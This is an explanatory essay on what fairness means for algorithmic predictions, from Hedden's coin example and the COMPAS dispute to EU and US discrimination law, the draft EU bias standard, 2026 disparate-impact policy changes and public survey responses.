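Many researchers took the impossibility results to mean that a predictor must be unfair to someone. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that this assumes both measures capture something important. If one of them does not, a tool can fail it without being unfair. Long argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) goes further and tests eleven measures, three for scores and eight for yes-or-no predictions. Hedden describes a predictor that is obviously fair and checks which measures it fails. If a fair predictor can fail a measure, fairness does not require meeting it. Hedden asks only whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group. It might be unfair in other ways, such as by penalising everyone who makes poor eye contact.

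Imagine that each person gets a weighted coin at random, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. To predict whose coin will land heads, a predictor uses the number on the label as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could make better predictions.

Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

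| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
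| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Every row except the base rate is a proposed measure of fairness, and the predictor fails all ten. The only proposed measure it passes is calibration within groups, which is not among the ten. It passes because 75% of people in each room with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the same holds for every other score. The base rates are equal, so the impossibility results do not explain the failures. The failures arise because most coins in room A are easy to predict, while those in room B have nearly even odds. A coin labelled 0.6 would get the same score and the same prediction in either room.

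This counts against both sides of the COMPAS dispute. The predictor fails ProPublica's test of equal error rates and Northpointe's test of equally reliable flags. It passes only the test that Anthony Flores and colleagues applied to the scores.

One could object that nobody acts on these predictions, so they can't be unfair to anyone. Hedden answers that this concedes the main point, that the predictor is fair. If unfairness arises only when someone acts on a prediction, it is more natural to blame the decision than the prediction. Hedden also suggests adding prizes and penalties to the game, and thinks that even then nobody would suffer because of the room they were in.

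Hedden claims only that the example rules out every measure except calibration. It does not show that fairness requires calibration, and he argues for that separately, on the ground that without calibration the same score would mean different things for different groups. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts that this difference is unfair, because people don't usually consider it unfair when no algorithm is involved. For example, a good degree may predict job performance better among younger applicants than older ones, but few people would call an employer unfair just for giving it the same weight for both groups. If Lippert-Rasmussen is right, fairness may not require any of the eleven measures.

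### Hellman on belief and action

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguishes what to believe about people from what to do to them. Equal accuracy helps a judge decide how confident to be that a defendant with a given score will reoffend, but not what to do about it. Since fairness usually concerns how people treat each other, Hellman thinks equal accuracy is poorly suited to measuring it.

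For example, a juror who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still vote to acquit, because convicting an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Suppose jurors estimate the chance of guilt equally well in two groups but convict members of one group on weaker evidence. They will make more wrongful convictions for every wrongful acquittal in that group, so they treat the two groups unequally even though their beliefs are equally accurate.

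This is why Hellman looks at the balance between the two kinds of error. Dividing ProPublica's false positive rates by its false negative rates gives about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk at a higher rate than it wrongly rated them low risk, while the reverse was true for white defendants.

Hedden's predictor also has unequal ratios, 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason for suspicion, not as unfairness in itself, so the example does not refute her. The difference could arise because the data are biased or because the tool adds to an earlier injustice. For example, heavy policing of a neighbourhood may give a young man a record that later keeps him in jail before trial. Hedden also allows that failing a measure can be evidence of unfairness, so the two disagree less than their conclusions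 suggest.

The warning can be right or wrong. In the invented court groups used earlier to derive the conflict between measures, the ratios are 1 and about 0.43, and they would be the same whatever caused the gap in base rates. The warning is right if the gap comes only from policing, but the data may be sound if the base rates really differ. Telling these cases apart requires looking into how the arrests came about.

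Hellman may separate belief from action too sharply. In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a woman handed him her coat check and asked him to fetch her coat. Hedden uses the case to suggest that a belief about someone can be morally objectionable even if the believer never acts on it. Beliefs also lead to actions. A judge who wrongly thinks that a score of seven means the same thing for everyone will detain some people on a false estimate. So calibration is relevant to fair treatment, even if it is not enough to determine what fair treatment is.

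Hellman recommends making predictions more accurate, which reduces both kinds of error. Sometimes this means taking race into account. Unstable housing might predict reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, and a tool that ignores race would treat it as a sign of risk for both groups. Many designers avoid using race because they think the law forbids it, which Hellman disputes.

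### From coins to people

Hedden acknowledges that race is not like being in a room. Racial groups are partly a product of society, they have been the basis of oppression, and membership affects both how people live and what a tool records about them. Real groups with equal base rates are also unlikely to differ as sharply as the two rooms do. Hedden replies that none of this affects the argument, because a single fair predictor that fails a measure is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require satisfying that measure.

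The logic is correct, but it leaves room for a narrower claim, for instance that a court must equalise false positive rates when a group's base rate reflects past injustice and a flag leads to jail. The coin example cannot refute this, because it involves neither injustice nor jail. Hedden offers a second version in which people's characteristics come partly from unfair treatment, but he again assigns the people to rooms at random, which removes the connection between injustice and group that worries critics. Still, people who hold the narrower claim need to argue for it, not just point out that people aren't coins.

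Suppose we put the connection back. Heads now stands for a new arrest, and years ago officials bent the coins of everyone in room B to make heads more likely. The labels are still accurate. Hedden would say that the officials acted unfairly but the predictor is fair. A critic would say that jailing people because of their labels makes them suffer twice for the same wrong. If we apply Chalmers's test and drop the word "fair", both could agree that officials wronged people in room B, that the labels are accurate, and that there may be good reason not to jail anyone because of a label. Hedden accepts that people should sometimes change or abandon a fair predictor because of its consequences. Much of this dispute is therefore verbal, but the practical question of who should put things right remains, since a company that is told its predictor is fair has less reason to change it.

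*People Are Not Coins*, a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that Hedden's reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. It accepts that fairness does not require every system to satisfy the disputed measures, but holds that fairness might require this of some of the most common systems. The label on a coin in Hedden's example describes that coin, while a risk score usually describes how often other people with similar records were arrested. The same person's score will also vary with the choice of what to record.

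A lender might, for example, serve two districts with 200 applicants each. In each district, 100 applicants have a 5% chance of defaulting and 100 have a 35% chance. The lender refuses anyone whose score is above 15%. In the first district it reads full applications, can tell the two groups apart, and refuses only the riskier 100. In the second it looks only at the postcode, gives everyone a score of 20%, and refuses them all. The scores are calibrated in both districts, including the second, where about 40 of the 200 applicants would default if given loans. But 100 low-risk applicants there are refused only because the lender didn't read their applications.

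Error rates reveal this, although calibration does not. Among people who would have repaid, the lender refuses 41% in the first district and 100% in the second. The example is consistent with Hedden's view that calibration is probably not enough for fairness and that a tool may have to meet conditions on how it works internally. But it shows how much the coin example depends on the predictor's information. Hedden's predictor is plainly fair because it has the best possible information about everyone. Real tools do not, and they may have much worse information about some groups than others.

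So the argument carries over in part. It shows that unequal error rates do not prove a tool unfair, but the gap in the COMPAS figures could still reflect unfairness. Some philosophers have since defended revised versions of the error-rate measures as requirements of fair procedure, so whether fairness requires some version of them remains open.

### Which kind of equality

Hedden and Hellman both assume that fairness means treating groups equally in some respect. Political philosophers have argued for decades about what that respect should be. Reuben Binns (2018), in *Fairness in Machine Learning: Lessons from Political Philosophy*, uses their work to show that people who choose between fairness measures are taking sides in that argument, often without realising it.

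Luck egalitarians think it unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck, but accept some inequalities that result from people's own choices. The COMPAS questionnaire asks about employment, housing and criminal behaviour among friends and family. People don't choose whether a brother has a criminal record, so a luck egalitarian has reason to object to the question about family even if the answer improves the predictions. The view also affects the choice of fairness measure. A luck egalitarian has a much stronger case for moving towards statistical parity if base rates differ because one group grew up with worse schools and more policing than if they differ because of free choices.

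Relational egalitarians care less about who gets what than about whether people can live together as equals. They would worry if a "high risk" label marked some citizens as inferior, even if error rates were equal across groups. Others follow Michael Walzer, who held that different goods call for different principles of distribution. On this view, no single measure of fairness would suit bail, loans and university places alike.

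These theories do not translate directly into formulas. A luck egalitarian needs to know what caused a difference in base rates before favouring any measure, and a table of predictions and outcomes cannot show that. Some disputes that look philosophical are therefore partly about history or sociology, and better evidence could narrow them.

Equality may also not be the right aim. Himmelreich and colleagues note that fairness metrics typically express equality mathematically, although philosophers have developed at least two alternatives. Prioritarians think that helping people matters more the worse off they are, and sufficientarians want everyone to have enough. Suppose a court can choose between two tools. The first wrongly flags 30% of the people who would stay out of trouble in each of two groups. The second wrongly flags 28% in one group and 15% in the other. The first tool scores better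 on an egalitarian metric, although both groups would be better off with the second. A prioritarian would choose the second. A sufficientarian who thinks that anything below 35% is acceptable would accept either. On almost every measure in the COMPAS dispute, a tool with equal rates would score better, however high those rates were.

### Green and the limits of the formula

Ben Green argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022) that the debate over fairness measures starts too late. Researchers usually look at a single decision, such as whether to release a defendant, and ask how to make the predictions behind it fair. Green calls this approach formal algorithmic fairness. It takes for granted both the existing inequalities between the people being judged and the consequences of a bad score, so reformers can only choose between conflicting measures.

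Green's approach, which he calls substantive algorithmic fairness, begins with the social problem. Reformers can try to reduce the inequalities that make one group look riskier. They can also change the decision so that it affects fewer people or does less harm to people a tool rates as high risk. In pretrial justice, the first approach might mean investing in neighbourhoods with many arrests, and the second might mean detaining far fewer people. An algorithm might help with either, but the best reform might not involve one.

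This does not contradict the mathematics. The first approach would shrink the difference in base rates that causes the conflict, and the second would make the conflict matter less. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, also wants to widen the analysis, but for a different reason. He argues that most definitions of bias describe a departure from maximum profit and so reflect the interests of decision-makers. He would instead study how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups.

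The weakness of Green's approach is that it can take years. In the meantime, a judge who supports every reform on the list still has to decide whom to release, and a court that uses a score still has to choose a cutoff. This does not justify ignoring the wider problem, since people can work on both at once.

Hedden makes a similar point with an analogy to congestion charges. A city that charges drivers to enter the centre at rush hour takes a larger share of poor drivers' incomes than of rich drivers'. Hedden thinks the city would do better to keep the charge simple and cut taxes for people on low incomes than to scrap the charge or add complicated exemptions. In the same way, a government could leave a fair predictor alone and deal with injustice through criminal justice reform, or through different risk thresholds for different groups. Hedden admits that this may be politically impossible,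 and that the people who design predictors often control nothing else. In that case, a more complicated charge may be the second-best option.

Green and Hedden therefore agree that changing the formula is often the wrong remedy, but they differ about where to begin. Hedden's advice suits an agency that already has good reason to make predictions, while Green's suits one that hasn't yet asked whether it needs them.

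### When several readings are right

There may be no single correct account of what fairness requires. Chalmers thinks this is normal for philosophical terms. Several useful concepts are closely related, and it matters little which one gets the name. He suggests asking what people want a concept to do, and then looking for something that can do it. On this view, a court has a reason to want calibration if its judges need to read scores the same way for everyone. An auditor looking for signs of bad data has a reason to compare error ratios. The court and the auditor can mean different things by "fair" without either being confused.

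Under this kind of pluralism, some readings are still better than others for a given purpose. Plunkett and Sundell imagine a biologist and a chef who disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit. Both use a good definition, but the biologist's is better in a biology class because it groups things that belong together in nature. Similarly, a fairness measure that works for one purpose can be wrong for another. Statistical parity, for example, suits hiring better than predicting reoffending.

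Some fairness metrics are bad for almost any purpose. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a metric should not discourage people from collecting data, and that giving small groups less weight does this. Suppose a system is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The gap of 0.7 is multiplied by 0.01 to give 0.007. With a tolerance of 0.01, the system passes. If researchers collect more data on the group until it makes up 20% of the total, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 and the same system fails. The developer could make it pass again by discarding the new data. Egalitarians and prioritarians can both reject such a metric without settling their dispute.

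A pluralist can also object to how someone chose a measure. With eleven to pick from, a company can often find one that its tool passes. Even Hedden's coin predictor, which fails ten of them, passes one. A company that looks at the results first and then announces what it means by "fair" has not adopted a reading of fairness. Long's challenge applies here too, since being on the list doesn't show that a measure matters, and whoever adds one owes some account of why people should care about it.

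Pluralism leaves the hardest cases unresolved, because sometimes two good readings of fairness conflict and an agency can act on only one. Gallie would have expected this of a contested concept. A pluralist can still ask the agency to choose for a reason it could give to the people who lose by the choice. A county might tell a defendant whom it wrongly detained that it chose calibrated scores so that its judges would not have to guess what a score of seven meant for each race. The defendant might still think the county should have cared more about false positives, and neither would be misusing the word "fair".

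## What fairness means in law

An agency that has chosen one reading of fairness may still have to defend it in court, where the word has other meanings. The law has at least four tests of fairness, and a claimant has to show something different under each.

| Legal test | Who must meet it | What a claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Fair procedure | Courts and public bodies | The body skipped a step it owed them, such as notice, reasons, a hearing or an unbiased decision-maker |
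| Non-discrimination | Employers, lenders, landlords and many others | Someone treated them worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or a neutral rule put their group at a disadvantage |
| Fair processing of data (EU) | Organisations that handle personal data | An organisation handled their data unfairly and, if they want compensation, harmed them by doing so |
| Ban on unfair practices | Businesses that deal with consumers | In the EU, a business fell short of professional diligence in a way likely to distort an average consumer's choices. In the US, it caused substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs |

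Suppose a lender's software rejects a woman's loan application. She may have a discrimination claim if the software disadvantages women without good reason, a data claim if the lender scored her on information it should not have used, and a consumer claim if it misled her about how it would decide. She can win one of these claims and lose the others. A private lender probably does not owe her the kind of hearing that a public body might.

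Fair procedure concerns how officials reach a decision, so a claimant can win even if the decision was right. US courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden of those safeguards on the government. A benefit claimant who had no chance to respond to a fraud score has a procedural complaint even if the score was accurate. The usual remedy is a new decision, which may come out the same way.

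The requirement of fair processing comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, under which organisations must process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". Some scholars think "fairly" adds little to "transparent". *Fairness as crowd-pleaser* argues that it adds a duty to take everyone's interests into account, so that no single interest overrides the rest. A lender that scored applicants on their friends' debts might breach that duty even if it did so openly. The GDPR also has separate rules for scores that count as automated decisions.

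### "Fair" in EU laws on AI

Fairness plays a surprisingly small role in four EU laws that govern AI, according to Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026). In the GDPR, fairness governs the processing of data, not how an AI system treats people, and its meaning is still disputed. The Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest online platforms, uses the word mainly for the policy goal of "fair markets". The Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, pursues similar goals through transparency, diligence and the balancing of fundamental rights, but its binding provisions never apply the word to an algorithmic process.

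The AI Act mentions fairness only in its recitals, the introductory text that explains a law's aims, and imposes no fairness requirement on AI systems or their operators. The European Parliament proposed a fairness principle, but the final text does not include it. Davis and Schwemer expect fairness to take practical form under the Act through technical standards, or through duties with other names, such as transparency and non-discrimination. In an earlier version of their work, described in the University of Copenhagen's *CIIR lunch seminar*, they concluded that fair AI is better as a policy ambition than as a legal standard.

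A company that advertises its software as "fair under the AI Act" therefore has no fairness rule to cite. EU non-discrimination law still gives affected people some protection, because it applies to decisions whether or not they are made with software.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) explains both and applies them to well-known algorithms. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than a person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. A police force that refused all women would discriminate directly. If it instead refused everyone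 shorter than 1.70 metres, it would exclude far more women than men. The Court of Justice of the EU treated such a height rule as indirect discrimination in *Kalliri*.

The difference matters because an employer can justify indirect discrimination much more easily, by showing that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Direct discrimination is unlawful apart from a few specific exceptions, even if nobody meant any harm.

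A claimant needs only enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, which the other side must then disprove. Statistics can help but are not essential. In 2022 a Dutch student complained that the face-recognition check in her university's exam software often failed, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights held in an interim judgment that her experience, together with research on face recognition, was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university, which could still try to show that it had not discriminated.

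EU directives prohibit discrimination only on specific grounds. In employment, these are race or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, they are only race or ethnic origin and sex. A lender whose software disadvantages poor people does not break these directives for that reason alone. Combinations of characteristics can also go unprotected. In *Parris*, the court found no combined discrimination by age and sexual orientation where the claimant could not prove discrimination on either ground separately.

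It can be hard to tell whether an algorithm discriminates directly or indirectly. Amazon developed a recruitment tool that marked down applicants who had attended a women's college, though the company says it never used the tool. The software did not record applicants' sex, which suggests indirect discrimination. But the Court of Justice held in *Dekker* that refusing someone because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inseparably linked to sex. In *Jyske Finans*, it found no such link between country of birth and ethnic origin. Weerts and colleagues cannot say with confidence how the court would classify attendance at a women's college. If it counted as indirect discrimination, an employer might defend the tool by pointing to its accuracy, but that would be a poor defence if the tool had accurately learned to copy biased hiring decisions.

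In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used Dutch citizenship as a factor in a model that scored applicants for risk, and applicants without it could get higher scores and closer checks. The Dutch data protection authority analysed this as indirect discrimination, although it looks direct. Nationality alone did not determine who was eligible, so the administration could have asked instead whether a foreign applicant was registered in the Netherlands or had a valid residence permit. Many parents could not have made that argument themselves, because when they asked for their files they received pages of blacked-out text.

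### Why courts have not set a threshold

Developers often want to know what value a fairness metric must have for a system to be legal. Weerts and colleagues say the answer is usually some variation of "it depends".

In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice considered a rule that employees needed two years' service to claim compensation for dismissal. 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement, and the court thought the difference did not look considerable. The same figures mean the rule excluded 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women, so women were about 38% more likely to be excluded. A threshold would have to specify which comparison to use as well as how large a gap to allow. The court has used statistics inconsistently and often does not state its thresholds.

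The history behind a gap can matter as much as its size. *YS v NK* concerned a cut to certain large pensions, which the claimant argued mainly hurt older men. An Advocate General, who advises the court, replied that any such effect would probably reflect men's still higher pay and larger share of management posts. In the Advocate General's view, the cut did not worsen existing inequality, so it needed less justification. Weerts and colleagues take this as evidence that indirect discrimination law aims to stop rules from reinforcing inequality, not to remove every imbalance. The opinion is limited evidence of the court's own view, and Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that the court does not follow this principle consistently. But a formula that measures only the size of a gap could not capture the Advocate General's distinction.

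To decide whether a practice is justified, a judge has to consider how serious the harm is, how important the aim is, and whether something less discriminatory would work just as well. A judge cannot settle these questions with a formula.

Sandra Wachter and colleagues call the court's approach "contextual equality" and argue that developers cannot automate it. But they propose a metric that fits the court's reasoning relatively well. It compares groups after accounting for legitimate reasons for a difference. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a university where engineering accepts 50% of its applicants and psychology accepts 10%.

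| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied to engineering | 80 | 20 |
| Accepted by engineering | 40 | 10 |
| Applied to psychology | 20 | 80 |
| Accepted by psychology | 2 | 8 |
| Total accepted | 42% | 18% |

The university fails statistical parity but treats men and women equally within each subject. It therefore seems not to have discriminated, unless it kept psychology small because mostly women wanted to study it. The metric helps frame the legal question, but someone still has to decide whether choice of subject is a legitimate reason for the gap.

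These arguments explain why nobody can extract a threshold from existing case law, but a legislature might still be able to set one, and even a rough threshold might help in deciding which systems to investigate.

### When correcting a model needs its own justification

Suppose a hiring tool rejects too many women, so its developer lowers their pass mark from 70 to 65. The tool now accepts a woman who scores 66 and rejects a man who scores 68. He is rejected because of his sex, so the correction may itself be direct discrimination. In the EU, the employer would probably have to defend it as positive action, the legal term for measures that favour a disadvantaged group to achieve equality in practice.

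Weerts and colleagues compare group-specific pass marks to quotas. In *Kalanke* and *Marschall*, the Court of Justice accepted only flexible quotas, not automatic or unconditional ones. A pass mark written into software is automatic unless a person can depart from it. EU law also allows positive action without requiring it, so an employer could not claim that the law required group-specific pass marks.

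Many corrections avoid this problem. Dropping an irrelevant question changes the test for everyone, and training a face-recognition system on more photographs of dark-skinned women can help them without making anyone else worse off. The hardest case is a test that underestimates one group. If women who score 65 do the job as well as men who score 70, the developer can argue that different pass marks treat equally good applicants equally. The argument is reasonable if there is strong evidence of the measurement error, but a court might still reject the rule because it sorts people by sex.

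Developers can also equalise results by making things worse for the better-off group, and some fairness algorithms do this. The Court of Justice took the opposite approach in *Cresco*, a case about a law on religious holidays. It held that an employer had to extend a benefit to the workers who lacked it and could not simply withdraw it from those who had it.

US law is stricter about employment tests. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An American employer that copied the 70 and 65 pass marks would break it.

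### The draft European standard on bias

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for certain biases in their data and reduce them, but it does not specify how much bias is acceptable. Meding (2025) suggests in *It's complicated* that the Act's rules may point both to traditional non-discrimination law and to the fairness concepts of machine learning. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details. A developer that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

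The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* describes a working draft that went out for consultation in March 2026. Public comment on a later draft opened in October, and the German standards body DIN's project entry, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a version dated November. The standards bodies had hoped to move faster, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have key standards available by the end of 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that drafts can skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well.

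*Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes what the draft would require. The draft acknowledges that a system cannot optimise every bias metric at once. A company must identify the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, then choose and justify a metric for each risk. It must set its error tolerances before testing and record all this in a "bias profile". The tests treat a system as unacceptable until the company shows otherwise. They must cover the data and the system's output, but testing real-world outcomes is only recommended. Under such a standard, a health programme like the one Obermeyer studied could test its cost predictions and would not have to find out who went without care.

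*Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) sets out the case for leaving detail to standards. Legislators can keep the law general while technical experts update the methods, and companies get more legal certainty. Codified measures also make audits easier. An inspector can check whether a company set its tolerance before it saw the results, which makes it harder for the company to pick a test that its system is sure to pass. If several companies had to report the same measure, buyers could compare their products.

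The case against a standard is that, as Davis and Schmidt point out, the legislature left difficult moral questions open and handed them to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. Those bodies may lack the legitimacy to answer them, and people with conflicting interests may never agree on an answer. A standard could also be too vague to help anyone or too rigid for the many different uses of AI. According to DIN's summary, the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so the companies' own aims help determine what counts as bias. The companies must start from the Charter's list, which limits this freedom, but they still choose the metrics and tolerances.

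Napolitano adds that affected people will not see those choices. The bias profile goes to the authorities, not to job applicants, and most developers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. The rulings on Facebook's job adverts, for instance, followed a campaign group's investigation, not a disclosure by the company.

The draft mostly standardises a procedure rather than a definition of fairness. Two companies selling similar hiring tools could choose conflicting metrics and both comply. That is less predictable than a fixed threshold, but it lets a hospital and an employer use different measures for good reasons. Publishing the bias profiles would answer much of Napolitano's objection without requiring everyone to use the same metric. Compliance with the standard would not settle a discrimination claim, because the presumption covers only the AI Act.

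### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has a similar pair of concepts, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic, whereas direct discrimination in the EU does not require intent. Disparate impact covers neutral practices that harm one group more than another without adequate justification.

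The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

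A claim now has three steps. Suppose a screening tool accepts 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants.

1. A rejected applicant must show that this particular tool caused the disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the tool is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

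Statistical parity corresponds roughly to the first step. As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a group's selection rate as suspicious if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is three-fifths. Some computer scientists call statistical parity "disparate impact", but that leaves out the other two steps. A tool can fail the four-fifths rule and still be legal because it measures something the job needs.

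The second step resembles a test of construct validity. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), says the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. Accuracy measures can help an employer answer that question, and unequal error rates can help an applicant argue that another tool would be better, but neither decides the case alone. Equal rates are no defence to a disparate treatment claim if an employer deliberately used race against someone.

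Title VII does not cover criminal sentencing. A defendant who challenged COMPAS for racial bias under the Constitution would face *Washington v. Davis* (1976), which held that a neutral law is not invalid simply because it affects one race more than another. The false positive rates ProPublica reported would not be enough without evidence of discriminatory purpose.

### What has changed in US policy since April 2025

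In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) recounts. Agencies have since gone further:

- **Federally funded programmes.** The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own civil rights regulations in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) report similar moves by two other departments in June and July 2026.
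- **Lending.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rule on equal credit from July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. By August, the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims, as Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reported.
- **Employment.** Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent a plan to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review. On December 8, 2026, the agency voted to stop requiring companies to report the demographics of their workforces, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

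The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion dated June 9, makes the fullest legal argument for these changes. It concludes that the EEOC's reading of Title VII is unconstitutional because it punishes employers for unequal results without regard to their likely intent. The Office instead reads disparate impact as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. An employer could then defend a screening tool with much weaker evidence that it measures ability to do the job.

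The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the older reading pushes employers to discriminate. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court ruled against the city. The risk is real, since an employer afraid of a lawsuit may care more about the racial balance of its results than about the quality of its test. But an employer can avoid liability without discarding results, by showing that its test is relevant to the job or by choosing a better one before anyone takes it. The Office objects even to neutral changes if the employer makes them to alter the racial balance. Yet under Title VII's third step, employers are liable if they refuse an equally effective alternative with less impact, and it is hard to see how they could look for one without considering racial results.

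The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. Mondaq's *Regulation B rulemaking finalized* advised lenders in spring 2026 not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because they could still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. At least two lawsuits challenge the lending rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second on October 29, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from a group representing them.

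NFHA (2026), a fair-housing organisation, reports that fourteen state attorneys general have said they will keep enforcing civil rights protections. An employer whose software accepts 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants is much less likely to face action from the EEOC than in early 2025, but a rejected applicant can still sue.

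## What affected people and practitioners take fairness to mean

An applicant who sues an employer has to describe the unfairness in terms that a court recognises. In an interview or a survey, the same applicant might complain about not getting something the employer had no legal duty to provide, such as a conversation with a human.

When survey respondents call an algorithm unfair, their answer is easy to misread because it can reflect their values, a misunderstanding or the wording of the question. For example, three people might be told that a hiring tool accepts the same percentage of male and female applicants, and all three might call it unfair. The first understands the rule but thinks that only merit should count. The second wrongly believes that the rule forces the company to hire equal numbers of men and women. The third would have called the tool fair if the questionnaire had described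 it as a statistical model instead of artificial intelligence. A clearer explanation of the rule would change only the second person's answer.

### What members of the public object to

In July 2021 the German Internet Panel, a survey that aims to represent the whole population, showed people short descriptions of computer programs used in banking, hiring, criminal justice and unemployment services. Respondents rated the fairness of each description and explained their first rating in their own words. Nobody gave them a definition of fairness. Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, analysed 3,697 of these explanations and sorted the reasons into 23 types, including these:

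| Reason | Share of all reasons given |
|---|---|
| Everyone is different, so a program cannot compare people | 17.1% |
| Data capture only a small part of a person's life | 13.7% |
| Only a human being should decide about another | 11.7% |
| A program is useful as an aid if a person decides | 9.3% |
| The person affected should get to talk to someone | 8.9% |
| Programs are objective | 3.9% |
| Nobody can see how the program decides | 0.6% |
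| The data contain past discrimination | 0.3% |

The most common complaint is about statistical prediction itself. "You can NOT compare apples with oranges," one respondent wrote. Even a tool with equal error rates across groups would compare the respondent with other people, so no group fairness measure would resolve the complaint. *People Are Not Coins* makes a similar argument, that a risk score usually describes other people with similar records.

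Past discrimination, which researchers developed many fairness measures to detect, came up only 11 times. That doesn't show that Germans are indifferent to it, because half of the answers were no longer than 12 words, and people writing that little tend to put down whatever comes to mind first. The descriptions also may not have made people think of discrimination. One about hiring, for example, said the program compared applicants with existing employees but did not mention sex or race.

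Some respondents disagreed more about facts than about values. One thought full automation might help people who could not find work because of their appearance, while others expected software to shut people out unfairly. They may all have wanted everyone to have a fair chance at a job and differed only in what they expected the software to do.

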